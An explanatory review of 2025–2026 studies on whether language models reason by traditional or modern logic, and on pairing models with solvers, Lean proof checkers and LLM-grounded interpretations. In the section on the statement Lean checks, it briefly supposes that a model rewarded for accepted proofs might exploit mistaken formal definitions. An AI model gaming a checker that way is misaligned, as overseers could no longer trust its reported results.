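Whether some other answers are errors depends on which logic the examiner uses. In traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, "all A are B" entails "some A are B", because traditional logic assumes that there are As. Modern logic follows the nineteenth-century mathematician George Boole and drops that assumption, so "all A are B" means only that anything that is A is also B.

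Suppose a sign reads "all trespassers will pay a fine", and nobody ever trespasses. In modern logic the sentence is true, since no trespasser escapes the fine. But "some trespassers will pay a fine" is false, because there are no trespassers. The inference from "all As are Bs" to "some As are Bs" therefore fails when there are no As.

Traditional logic accepts 24 forms of syllogism. Modern logic accepts 15 of them and rejects the other nine, which need the extra assumption that the things they describe exist. In *A Syllogistic Probe*, Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used this difference to test which logic language models follow. They combined the 24 forms with 200 sets of terms, each in English and Chinese, to make 9,600 syllogisms. In half of the sets, the subject of the conclusion was something that doesn't exist, such as unicorns.

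A model that accepts all 24 forms agrees with traditional logic on every form and with modern logic on 15 of them, or 62.5 per cent. A model that follows modern logic perfectly gets the reverse scores. The table gives the percentage of agreement with modern logic in English.

| Model | Subject exists | Subject doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-0.6B** | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 63.0 | 63.4 |
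| **Qwen3-8B** | 69.6 | 64.6 |
| **Qwen3-8B, reasoning version** | 97.7 | 97.2 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 92.5 | 78.4 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 99.0 | 64.0 |
| **GPT-5** | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Zang and colleagues conclude that models move from traditional to modern logic as they get larger, at least in the Qwen family, and that training them to reason speeds up the change. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step had a weaker effect.

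The evidence for a traditional stage is weak, because every syllogism in the test is valid in traditional logic. A model that answers "valid" whatever the question would appear to follow traditional logic perfectly, and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B may be doing that.

The modern scores are more impressive, since a model has to separate 15 forms from nine. But in each of the nine, both premises are "all" or "no" statements and the conclusion begins with "some", which is true of none of the 15. A model could therefore get a perfect modern score by rejecting any syllogism that has "some" in the conclusion but not in the premises. That rule is correct in modern logic, but it is only one of several. To show that a model has the others, the test would need syllogisms that are invalid in both logics.

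Gemini 3 Pro's scores are the strangest because it followed modern logic for things that exist and traditional logic for things that don't, where the traditional assumption is plainly false. The main prompt even asked the model to consider whether the terms were empty. Zang and colleagues suggest that a counterexample is harder to construct when there are no instances to think about. Alternatively, the model may have read a premise about unicorns as part of a story in which unicorns exist.

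### One premise at a time

In *Immediate Inference*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest deductions. Immediate inference means drawing a conclusion about two categories from a single premise. One part is rewriting sentences. "No fish are mammals" becomes "no mammals are fish" (conversion), and "all mammals are animals" becomes "no mammals are non-animals" (obversion) or "all non-animals are non-mammals" (contraposition). The other part is judging whether a second sentence about the same categories must be true, must be false or could be either.

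They gave their 5,284-item test to eight models, the most advanced being o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found that models apply unstable standards and may fail an easy inference but pass a harder one. The table shows some results from the judging task, as percentages correct. The scoring follows traditional logic, and the fourth column adds the answer under modern logic.

| Premise | Sentence to judge | Traditional answer | Modern answer | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | GPT-4.1 |
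|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All S are P** | Some S are P | True | Could be either | 100 | 38 | 16 |
| **All S are P** | No S are P | False | Could be either | 100 | 23 | 73 |
| **All S are P** | Some S are not P | False | False | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| **No S are P** | Some S are not P | True | Could be either | 100 | 29 | 42 |
| **No S are P** | All S are P | False | Could be either | 100 | 36 | 87 |
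| **No S are P** | Some S are P | False | False | 100 | 100 | 99 |

The choice of logic explains most of o3's errors. In the judging task, o3 scored badly on exactly the four inferences that modern logic rejects and almost perfectly on the rest. But in the rewriting task, it turned "all S are P" into "some P are S" 97 per cent of the time, a step that, like those four inferences, assumes there are Ss. So o3 seems to switch standards depending on how the question is put.

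GPT-4.1's answers don't fit either logic. "No S are P" is false exactly when "some S are P" is true, so the first two rows are the same question in different words. GPT-4.1 gave the traditional answer 73 per cent of the time on one and 16 per cent on the other. This gap is much better evidence of unstable standards than o3's low scores.

The scoring may also be unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored only 10 per cent on the 50 items that asked for the contraposition of a "no" sentence. Jiang and colleagues accept only "no valid contraposition" as correct. Yet by their own rules, "no fish are mammals" gives "all fish are non-mammals", which gives "some non-mammals are fish". Obverting that sentence gives a weaker contrapositive, which traditional logic allows. If Gemini gave that answer, the scoring program marked a valid inference wrong.

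Jiang and colleagues also argue that immediate inference is a foundation for syllogisms. They used path analysis, a set of regressions that splits an effect into separate routes, to find out why larger models do better on syllogisms. For sentences that contradict the facts, moving up one size class had an effect of 0.043 × 0.949 = 0.041 through better judging and 0.196 × 0.054 = 0.011 through better rewriting. The direct effect was 0.074. The two immediate-inference routes therefore account for 0.052 of a total of 0.126, or about 41 per cent, close to the 40 per cent in the paper's abstract.

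The link between judging and syllogisms was strongest for nonsense words, with a coefficient of 1.31, and weak for true sentences, at 0.15. Jiang and colleagues infer that models use their knowledge as a shortcut when they can and otherwise rely on logic. This is plausible, but each analysis rests on only 16 data points, from eight models with two prompts each. Jiang and colleagues call the results exploratory and acknowledge that some general ability might improve both skills without either causing the other.

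Their training experiment tests more directly whether immediate inference is the foundation of syllogistic reasoning, and the results count against their view that it is. Training Qwen-2.5-7B on 768 examples of immediate inference raised its score on that skill from 39 to 91 per cent, but its score on syllogisms fell from 35 to 32. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 31 to 90 on immediate inference and dropped from 34 to 32 on syllogisms. Both models gained between 0.3 and 10 percentage points on seven other reasoning tests, but syllogisms should have improved the most if they were built on immediate inference.

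### A missing system or an uneven one?

People make many of the same errors, and we don't usually conclude that they have no grasp of "or" or "all". A model could likewise have a system of implication and still make mistakes when a phrase is familiar or a conclusion is appealing. But if we explain every mistake this way, no error could count as evidence against such a system. If a model has one, it should make fewer errors when it has time to reason, and it should give the same answer to questions that differ only in wording.

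Reasoning helps in several of these cases. The reasoning version of Qwen3-8B separated the 15 forms from the nine far better than the ordinary version did, and written reasoning sharply reduced the bias towards believable conclusions that Bertolazzi and colleagues measured. Jiang and colleagues found almost no benefit from telling models to think step by step, but they also told the models not to write the steps down, which removes most of the advantage.

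On the second test, models differ widely. GPT-5 gave the same verdict on every instance of each form, in both languages, whether or not the subject existed. GPT-4.1 gave contradictory answers to single-premise questions. The two small models that Jiang and colleagues trained learned immediate inference but did not get better at syllogisms. The results for GPT-4.1 and the small models look more like separate skills than one system applied unevenly.

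Some evidence also comes from inside networks. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* summarises a 2025 study that traced syllogistic inference through three stages in a network and found that attention heads encoding beliefs about the world could interfere with it. This is consistent with a mechanism that works but is applied unevenly, at least for syllogisms.

The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, and only Zang and colleagues tested them. The newest model in the unpuzzles results is o3, which had already closed much of the gap, and the spade experiment included no reasoning models. Current models may make far fewer of these errors. But greater ability won't settle whether "all" implies "some", because both answers are correct in their own logic, so someone has to choose one and state it.

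## Giving a language model an explicit logic

If language models are unreliable because they lack explicit rules of inference, adding such rules should help. Developers have tried three main designs, which differ in what the model still has to do.

| Design | The language model's job | The exact logic's job |
|---|---|---|
| **Translate and solve** | Turn text into formal statements | Derive the conclusion |
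| **Write and check** | Find a proof | Accept or reject the proof |
| **Interpret** | Judge whether simple statements are true | Combine the judgements |

### Translating text for a solver

Suppose a local rule exempts every small flat near the station from a tax, and someone asks whether a flat of 48 square metres, 300 metres from the station, is exempt. A language model might translate the rule as "for every y, if y is a flat, y's area is under 50 square metres and y is under 500 metres from the station, then y is exempt", and write down the flat's two measurements. The solver replaces y with the name of this flat, confirms that 48 is less than 50 and 300 is less than 500, and derives that the flat is exempt.

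Every step is valid, but the cutoff of 50 square metres is not in the original rule. If the model had written 45, the solver could not have derived the exemption. The translation determines the result before the solver starts, and a user who checks the derivation may not notice that the cutoff came from the model.

Even the answer "no" depends on the translation. With a cutoff of 45, the rule does not entail that the flat is taxed, because some other rule might exempt it. A system that answers "no" adds the assumption that anything it can't derive is false. Databases usually make this assumption, but nothing in the tax rule indicates whether it lists every exemption.

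A more careful translation would leave the cutoff open, stating, for example, that it lies between 40 and 60 square metres and that a flat is exempt if and only if it is smaller than the cutoff. The solver would then derive only what holds for every cutoff in that range. A flat of 38 square metres is exempt whatever the cutoff. For the flat of 48, the solver can derive neither that it is exempt nor that it isn't, so the system can pass the case to a person. This implements Fine's supervaluation theory using only crisp logic. But the model has to identify "small" as vague, and someone has to choose the ends of the range.

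With a solver, the risk of error also grows with the number of statements the model translates instead of the number of steps in the deduction. At the 2 per cent error rate used in the earlier calculation, a model doing the deduction itself would complete 200 steps correctly only about 2 per cent of the time. If it only has to translate ten statements, it would translate them all correctly about 82 per cent of the time, and the solver could then carry out the 200 steps without adding to the risk. But if the text is long and the deduction short, translation may add more errors than the solver prevents.

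That may be what happened in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, where Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o ten classification tasks from two collections, one of them legal. In one condition the model answered directly after seeing some examples, and in another it wrote code for Z3, a widely used solver. The solver version did worse on nine of the ten tasks and averaged 40 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for plain prompting.

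On one task about companies' supply-chain disclosures, the score fell from 58 per cent to 2. Guessing yes or no would get about half right, so many of the programs probably failed to run or reversed yes and no. The model supplied both the translation and the facts of each case, so the scores don't separate mistakes in one from mistakes in the other. The solver, Z3, also had very little to deduce. For the simplest problems, the prompt told the model to set a single variable, "decision", to true or false, and Z3 then checked whether it could be true, so it could only repeat the model's answer.

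In *LOGicalThought*, Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had more success with contracts, tax law, clinical trials and the rules of Dungeons & Dragons. Their system translates the relevant rules into a logic program that can handle exceptions, and a compiler removes any statement that isn't well formed. They report an overall improvement of about 12 per cent over ordinary prompting methods. However, the language model gives the final answer, using the program and the solver's results as context. This lets it override a bad translation, but because it can also override a good one, the solver's guarantee no longer covers the answer.

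Removing statements that don't compile is risky when rules have exceptions. If the tax rule ends with "unless the owner lets it to tourists" and only that part fails to compile, the remaining program exempts every holiday flat. Nananukul and colleagues recognise that the filter may discard important information, which is one reason they give the model the whole remaining program and not just the solver's answers. The compiler also can't detect a well-formed statement with the wrong meaning, such as a cutoff of 500 square metres instead of 50.

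Meaning can also change when a solver passes a formal result back to a language model. Bembenek (2025), in *Current Practices for Building LLM-Powered Reasoning Tools Are Ad Hoc*, points out that nothing guarantees the model will interpret the result as intended. For example, the solver might return "exempt(flat 12)", and the model might tell the owner that the flat is exempt from all local taxes.

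### Writing proofs for a checker

In the second design, the model does the reasoning and a program checks it. The best-known checker is Lean, the proof language that AlphaProof uses. Someone writes definitions, states a theorem in terms of them, and supplies a proof. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small core program tests each step against fixed rules, which are the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof. Unless the core program has a bug, it rejects every invalid proof a model submits.

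They can waste a lot of time, though. Many systems let a model guess, return the errors found by the checker and request another guess. Bembenek notes that nothing forces the model to take these errors into account, so the loop may never end, even if there are only finitely many possible answers. Bembenek proposes instead that a conventional program search through the possible derivations, using the model's guesses only to decide which to try first. If the search is fair, meaning it eventually reaches every derivation, a bad guess delays the answer but can't prevent it. This is still mostly a proposal, supported by one small trial with ChatGPT.

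Checked proofs nevertheless provide the strongest evidence so far about long deductions by AI. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced a large set of new results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, which means roughly that no fast method can do so unless a huge range of other hard problems also have fast methods.

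Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. This conjecture, from 1991, is roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment they are much less focused than in the worst case. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. OpenAI published Lean versions of both this proof and the Unique Games proof.

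The local smoothing proof was first written in ordinary mathematical prose. Yang Liang (2026), of the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and finished the Lean version the next day. The Unique Games proof also has a prose paper, dated 23 September, but the date doesn't show whether it came before the Lean version.

For local smoothing, then, Lean's rules confirmed a deduction the model had already found. This is strong evidence against the claim that a system can't reason over long distances without consulting stated rules. It doesn't show that the model's unchecked prose is reliable. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts 372 major results in the 6 October release and says only some had Lean certificates. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues".

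Lean can also verify a proof before anyone understands it. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found that she couldn't read the paper without AI help and that many of its citations were irrelevant. To find out what one component of the proof guaranteed, she asked OpenAI's Astra model, which pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper.

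### The statement that Lean checks

A checker verifies that a proof supports a formal statement, but it can't verify that the statement is the one people had in mind, because their intention isn't part of its input.

A mistake in translating a sentence into Lean can be very small. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and a subtraction that would go below 0 gives 0, so 45 − 48 is 0. Suppose areas are whole numbers of square metres, and someone writes "the flat is no larger than 45 square metres" as "45 minus the flat's area is at least 0". This looks right but is true of every flat. Lean would then accept a valid proof that a flat of 480 square metres is no larger than 45 square metres.

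A definition that applies to nothing causes the opposite problem. If a mistake in the units means that no flat counts as small, then "every small flat is exempt" is trivially true, just as the sign about trespassers is when nobody trespasses. A model rewarded for accepted proofs might find and use such mistakes even if nobody intended it to.

Test theorems can catch some of these errors. One test could be to prove that a flat of 480 square metres is not small, which would be impossible under the faulty definition. But each test is another formal statement that a person has to read and understand. Even if the intention is written down in more detail, someone still has to compare the formal text with what they meant, much as Achilles couldn't finish his argument by adding premises.

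*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that even with a machine-checked proof, people need to check what the formal statement means. It discusses another of OpenAI's October results, which disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that many claims about hard computing problems rely on.

A paper can also claim more than its checked theorem establishes. In December 2026, OpenAI published six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure, so a single exception disproves it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one such exception exists. The papers also claim that there are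 infinitely many, which is a stronger statement.

This problem is manageable in mathematics because the statement of a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof, and mathematicians largely agree on what the terms mean. A specialist can check the definitions behind the Unique Games Conjecture without following the proof. People don't agree to the same extent on what "small flat near the station" means. Lean can't check anything without exact definitions, so in this design people have to settle the meaning of every vague word first. The October proofs are therefore a success for crisp semantics in a field where crisp meanings suit the subject.

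### Letting the model supply the meanings

The third design comes closest to matching the slogan. The logic stays exact, while a language model determines whether words like "addictive" or "hateful" apply. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026), the model supplies the part of an interpretation that specifies what each predicate is true of.

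To check whether "Valium is a sedative" is true, the reasoning program asks the model whether it can verify the statement and, separately, whether it can refute it. The program can ask each question several times and take the majority answer. There are four possible results.

| | Can't refute | Can refute |
|---|---|---|
| **Can verify** | True | Conflict |
| **Can't verify** | Unknown | False |

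The program stores the result, so it can't change halfway through a derivation. The program then works out the status of longer sentences by fixed rules. "Not" swaps the two answers, so whatever verifies a statement refutes its negation. When the model gives usable answers, "A and B" is verified if both parts are, and refuted if at least one part is.

Under these rules, unlike in classical logic, a contradiction doesn't entail every statement. If the model both verifies and refutes "Valium is addictive", then that statement and its negation are both verified. "Ibuprofen is an opioid" can still be unverified, so the contradiction doesn't entail it.

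Tolerating contradictions means giving up some classical inferences. Suppose we know that a patient is allergic to penicillin or latex, and that she isn't allergic to penicillin. Classical logic lets us conclude that she is allergic to latex. In Allen and colleagues' logic this doesn't follow, because the statement that she is allergic to penicillin might be both verified and refuted, and then it could satisfy both premises by itself.

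In this logic, "Ann took ibuprofen" does not entail "Ann or Bob took ibuprofen". This is because the logic has an extra truth value for questions that the model fails to answer, and a sentence is undefined if any part of it has that value. The value never occurred in Allen and colleagues' experiments, but the logic has to allow for it.

The rules of derivation are sound and complete for this weaker logic, and Allen and colleagues prove that they remain so when a language model supplies the truth values. Once the program has stored the model's answers, they form a table of truth values, which is an ordinary interpretation of the logic. Conversely, the store could hold any ordinary interpretation. The two kinds of interpretation therefore make the same inferences valid, so the existing proofs still apply.

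The result is correct, but it doesn't show whether the model's answers are accurate. The rules would be sound and complete even if someone filled the table by tossing coins. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that wrong answers from the model can lead to false conclusions.

### Testing the two questions

Allen and colleagues tested the two-question method on 800 questions with proposed answers, half from a set of difficult science questions and half from a set of short factual ones. They used six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared the method with simply asking whether each answer was correct. Their measure, macro F1, gives equal weight to true and false answers, and 1 is a perfect score. The two-question method raised the score by about 0.06 on average. For example, it rose from 0.66 to 0.74 for the larger models on the factual questions.

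However, the method returned "conflict" or "unknown" instead of a verdict in about 46 per cent of cases. The baseline had to answer every question, and a judge that can skip nearly half of them should do better on the rest. A fairer comparison would let the baseline skip the same number of questions, starting with those where it was least confident. The method also used about twice as many tokens, and the average time rose from about 12 seconds to 34.

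Some of the conflicts may come from the prompts. In one version, the verification prompt told the model not to look for faults, while the refutation prompt told it to build a case that the answer was wrong. With prompts like these, the GPT models both verified and refuted the same answer 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for the Claude models. Allen and colleagues interpret conflicts as inconsistency in what a model has learned, but a model could also produce them by following instructions and arguing whichever side the prompt requests.

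"Unknown" can also have more than one cause. A model could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492. Allen and colleagues treat this as incomplete knowledge, yet the model mentioned Indigenous peoples, the Norse and the European point of view in its explanation. It seems to have had the relevant facts, but the difficulty was what "discovered" means. For the flat of 48 square metres, "unknown" or "conflict" would be a more honest answer than an invented cutoff. But the user couldn't tell from either answer whether to measure the flat again or clarify the rule, and neither gives a degree.

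Allen and colleagues also built a knowledge base about medicines with 28 rules and 200 facts, and deliberately included some false rules. From "all benzodiazepines are non-addictive" and "Valium is a benzodiazepine", the program derived that Valium is non-addictive, and GPT-4o refuted it. The program derived 712 statements and found 92 conflicts, including one for each of the 25 opioids that a false rule had classified as non-addictive. None of these conflicts stopped it from reasoning about other drugs. Because the researchers planted well-known errors, the test shows that the mechanism works, but not how many mistakes it would find in a real medical database.

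The whole run took under 13 minutes. Deriving the 712 statements took 0.006 seconds, and judging them with 4,272 calls to the language model took nearly all the rest of the time.

The choice of names matters here, unlike in ordinary logic, because the model judges a statement by the words in it. It can assess "Addictive(valium)" but not "Addictive(compound7)", even if compound7 is the database's name for Valium. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend names that a language model will recognise.

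### Leaving clauses as text

Oh and colleagues' own system, Logitext, also keeps vague words in ordinary language, but lets a solver and a model work on the same document. Their main example is a moderation policy. A message is disruptive if it addresses a group, the group is defined by something like nationality or gender, and the message involves bias, violence or genocide. Someone marks each of these five clauses in the text and gives it a name, and then writes the logical structure as a formula:

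disruptive = C1 and C2 and (C3 or C4 or C5)

To classify a message, the language model decides whether each clause is true, and the solver combines the answers. "Americans love ice cream" addresses a group defined by nationality, so C1 and C2 are true. It involves no violence or genocide, so the verdict depends on whether it is biased. The policy counts stereotyping as bias, but people could reasonably disagree about whether this message is biased. The solver receives only "true" or "false", so the formula can't represent the vagueness in the model's judgement.

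Logitext can also write test messages for a policy. The solver picks a combination of true and false clauses that satisfies the formula, such as bias but no violence or genocide. The model writes a message to match, checks it against each clause and revises it if necessary. If the model fails after a set number of attempts, the solver rules out that combination and tries another.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the ten classification tasks, with GPT-4o. The first five are legal.

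| Task | Plain prompting | Code for Z3 | Logitext |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length of warranties** | 50 | 19 | 61 |
| **Federal jurisdiction** | 76 | 35 | 83 |
| **Housing law** | 50 | 34 | 60 |
| **Supply chains: verification** | 58 | 2 | 59 |
| **Supply chains: certification** | 72 | 57 | 33 |
| **Grammatical or logical errors** | 41 | 44 | 50 |
| **Inappropriate passages** | 78 | 69 | 80 |
| **Abusive comments** | 75 | 38 | 63 |
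| **Conditional events** | 87 | 49 | 59 |
| **Static events** | 57 | 56 | 69 |

Logitext beat plain prompting on seven of the ten tasks, but its average was slightly lower, at 62 per cent against 64, because its three losses were large. It did far better than the Z3 code, which suggests that formalising a whole problem does more harm than formalising only its "ands" and "ors".

Even those words can be hard to formalise. Some of Logitext's errors on the legal tasks arose because the annotated version required every item in a list such as "x, y and z", when the items were only examples and any one of them was enough. In other cases the model misjudged a clause, although it got the right answer when it read the whole document at once.

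The solver helps more when a task has many possible combinations. Oh and colleagues asked models to list every combination of clauses that would satisfy a policy, and even GPT-5 missed more than 99 per cent of those that Z3 found. This is partly because their longest policy has 22 clauses, which gives 2²², or about 4.2 million, combinations to consider, so even a perfect reasoner could run out of space. But a solver should take over the work of listing combinations. When the task was to write a single suitable message, Logitext succeeded almost every time, even with the small model GPT-5-nano, while GPT-5 alone did noticeably worse.

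Errors can still occur in the exchange between the model and the solver. Oh and colleagues give an example in which the model had to make a political reference in a message without naming any politicians. It wrote about a video game with a building like the US Capitol. When asked whether the message named political figures, the checking model answered "true" and explained that no such names appeared. It apparently used "true" to mean that the message met the requirement. The system therefore recorded a failure and asked for another draft, even though the message had met that requirement.

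Oh and colleagues also tested individual clauses by running each message through a policy 100 times with the small model GPT-4.1-nano. Most clause judgements were right, but most messages had at least one wrong. The model consistently misjudged some clauses, including the one about gender. They argue that such an error often does no harm inside an "or", but this holds only if another part of the "or" is true anyway. Otherwise, if a message insults chess players and the model wrongly judges that gender defines the group, the policy treats chess players as a protected group.

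These errors were at least stable, since the model usually gave the same answer to the same clause. This makes it possible to find a clause that the model misreads and reword it, which is much harder when a model gives one verdict on a whole document. The same approach could expose a hidden cutoff. If the tax rule kept "small" as a text clause, its author could ask the model about flats of 40, 41, 42 square metres and so on, see where the answer changes, and decide whether that cutoff is acceptable.
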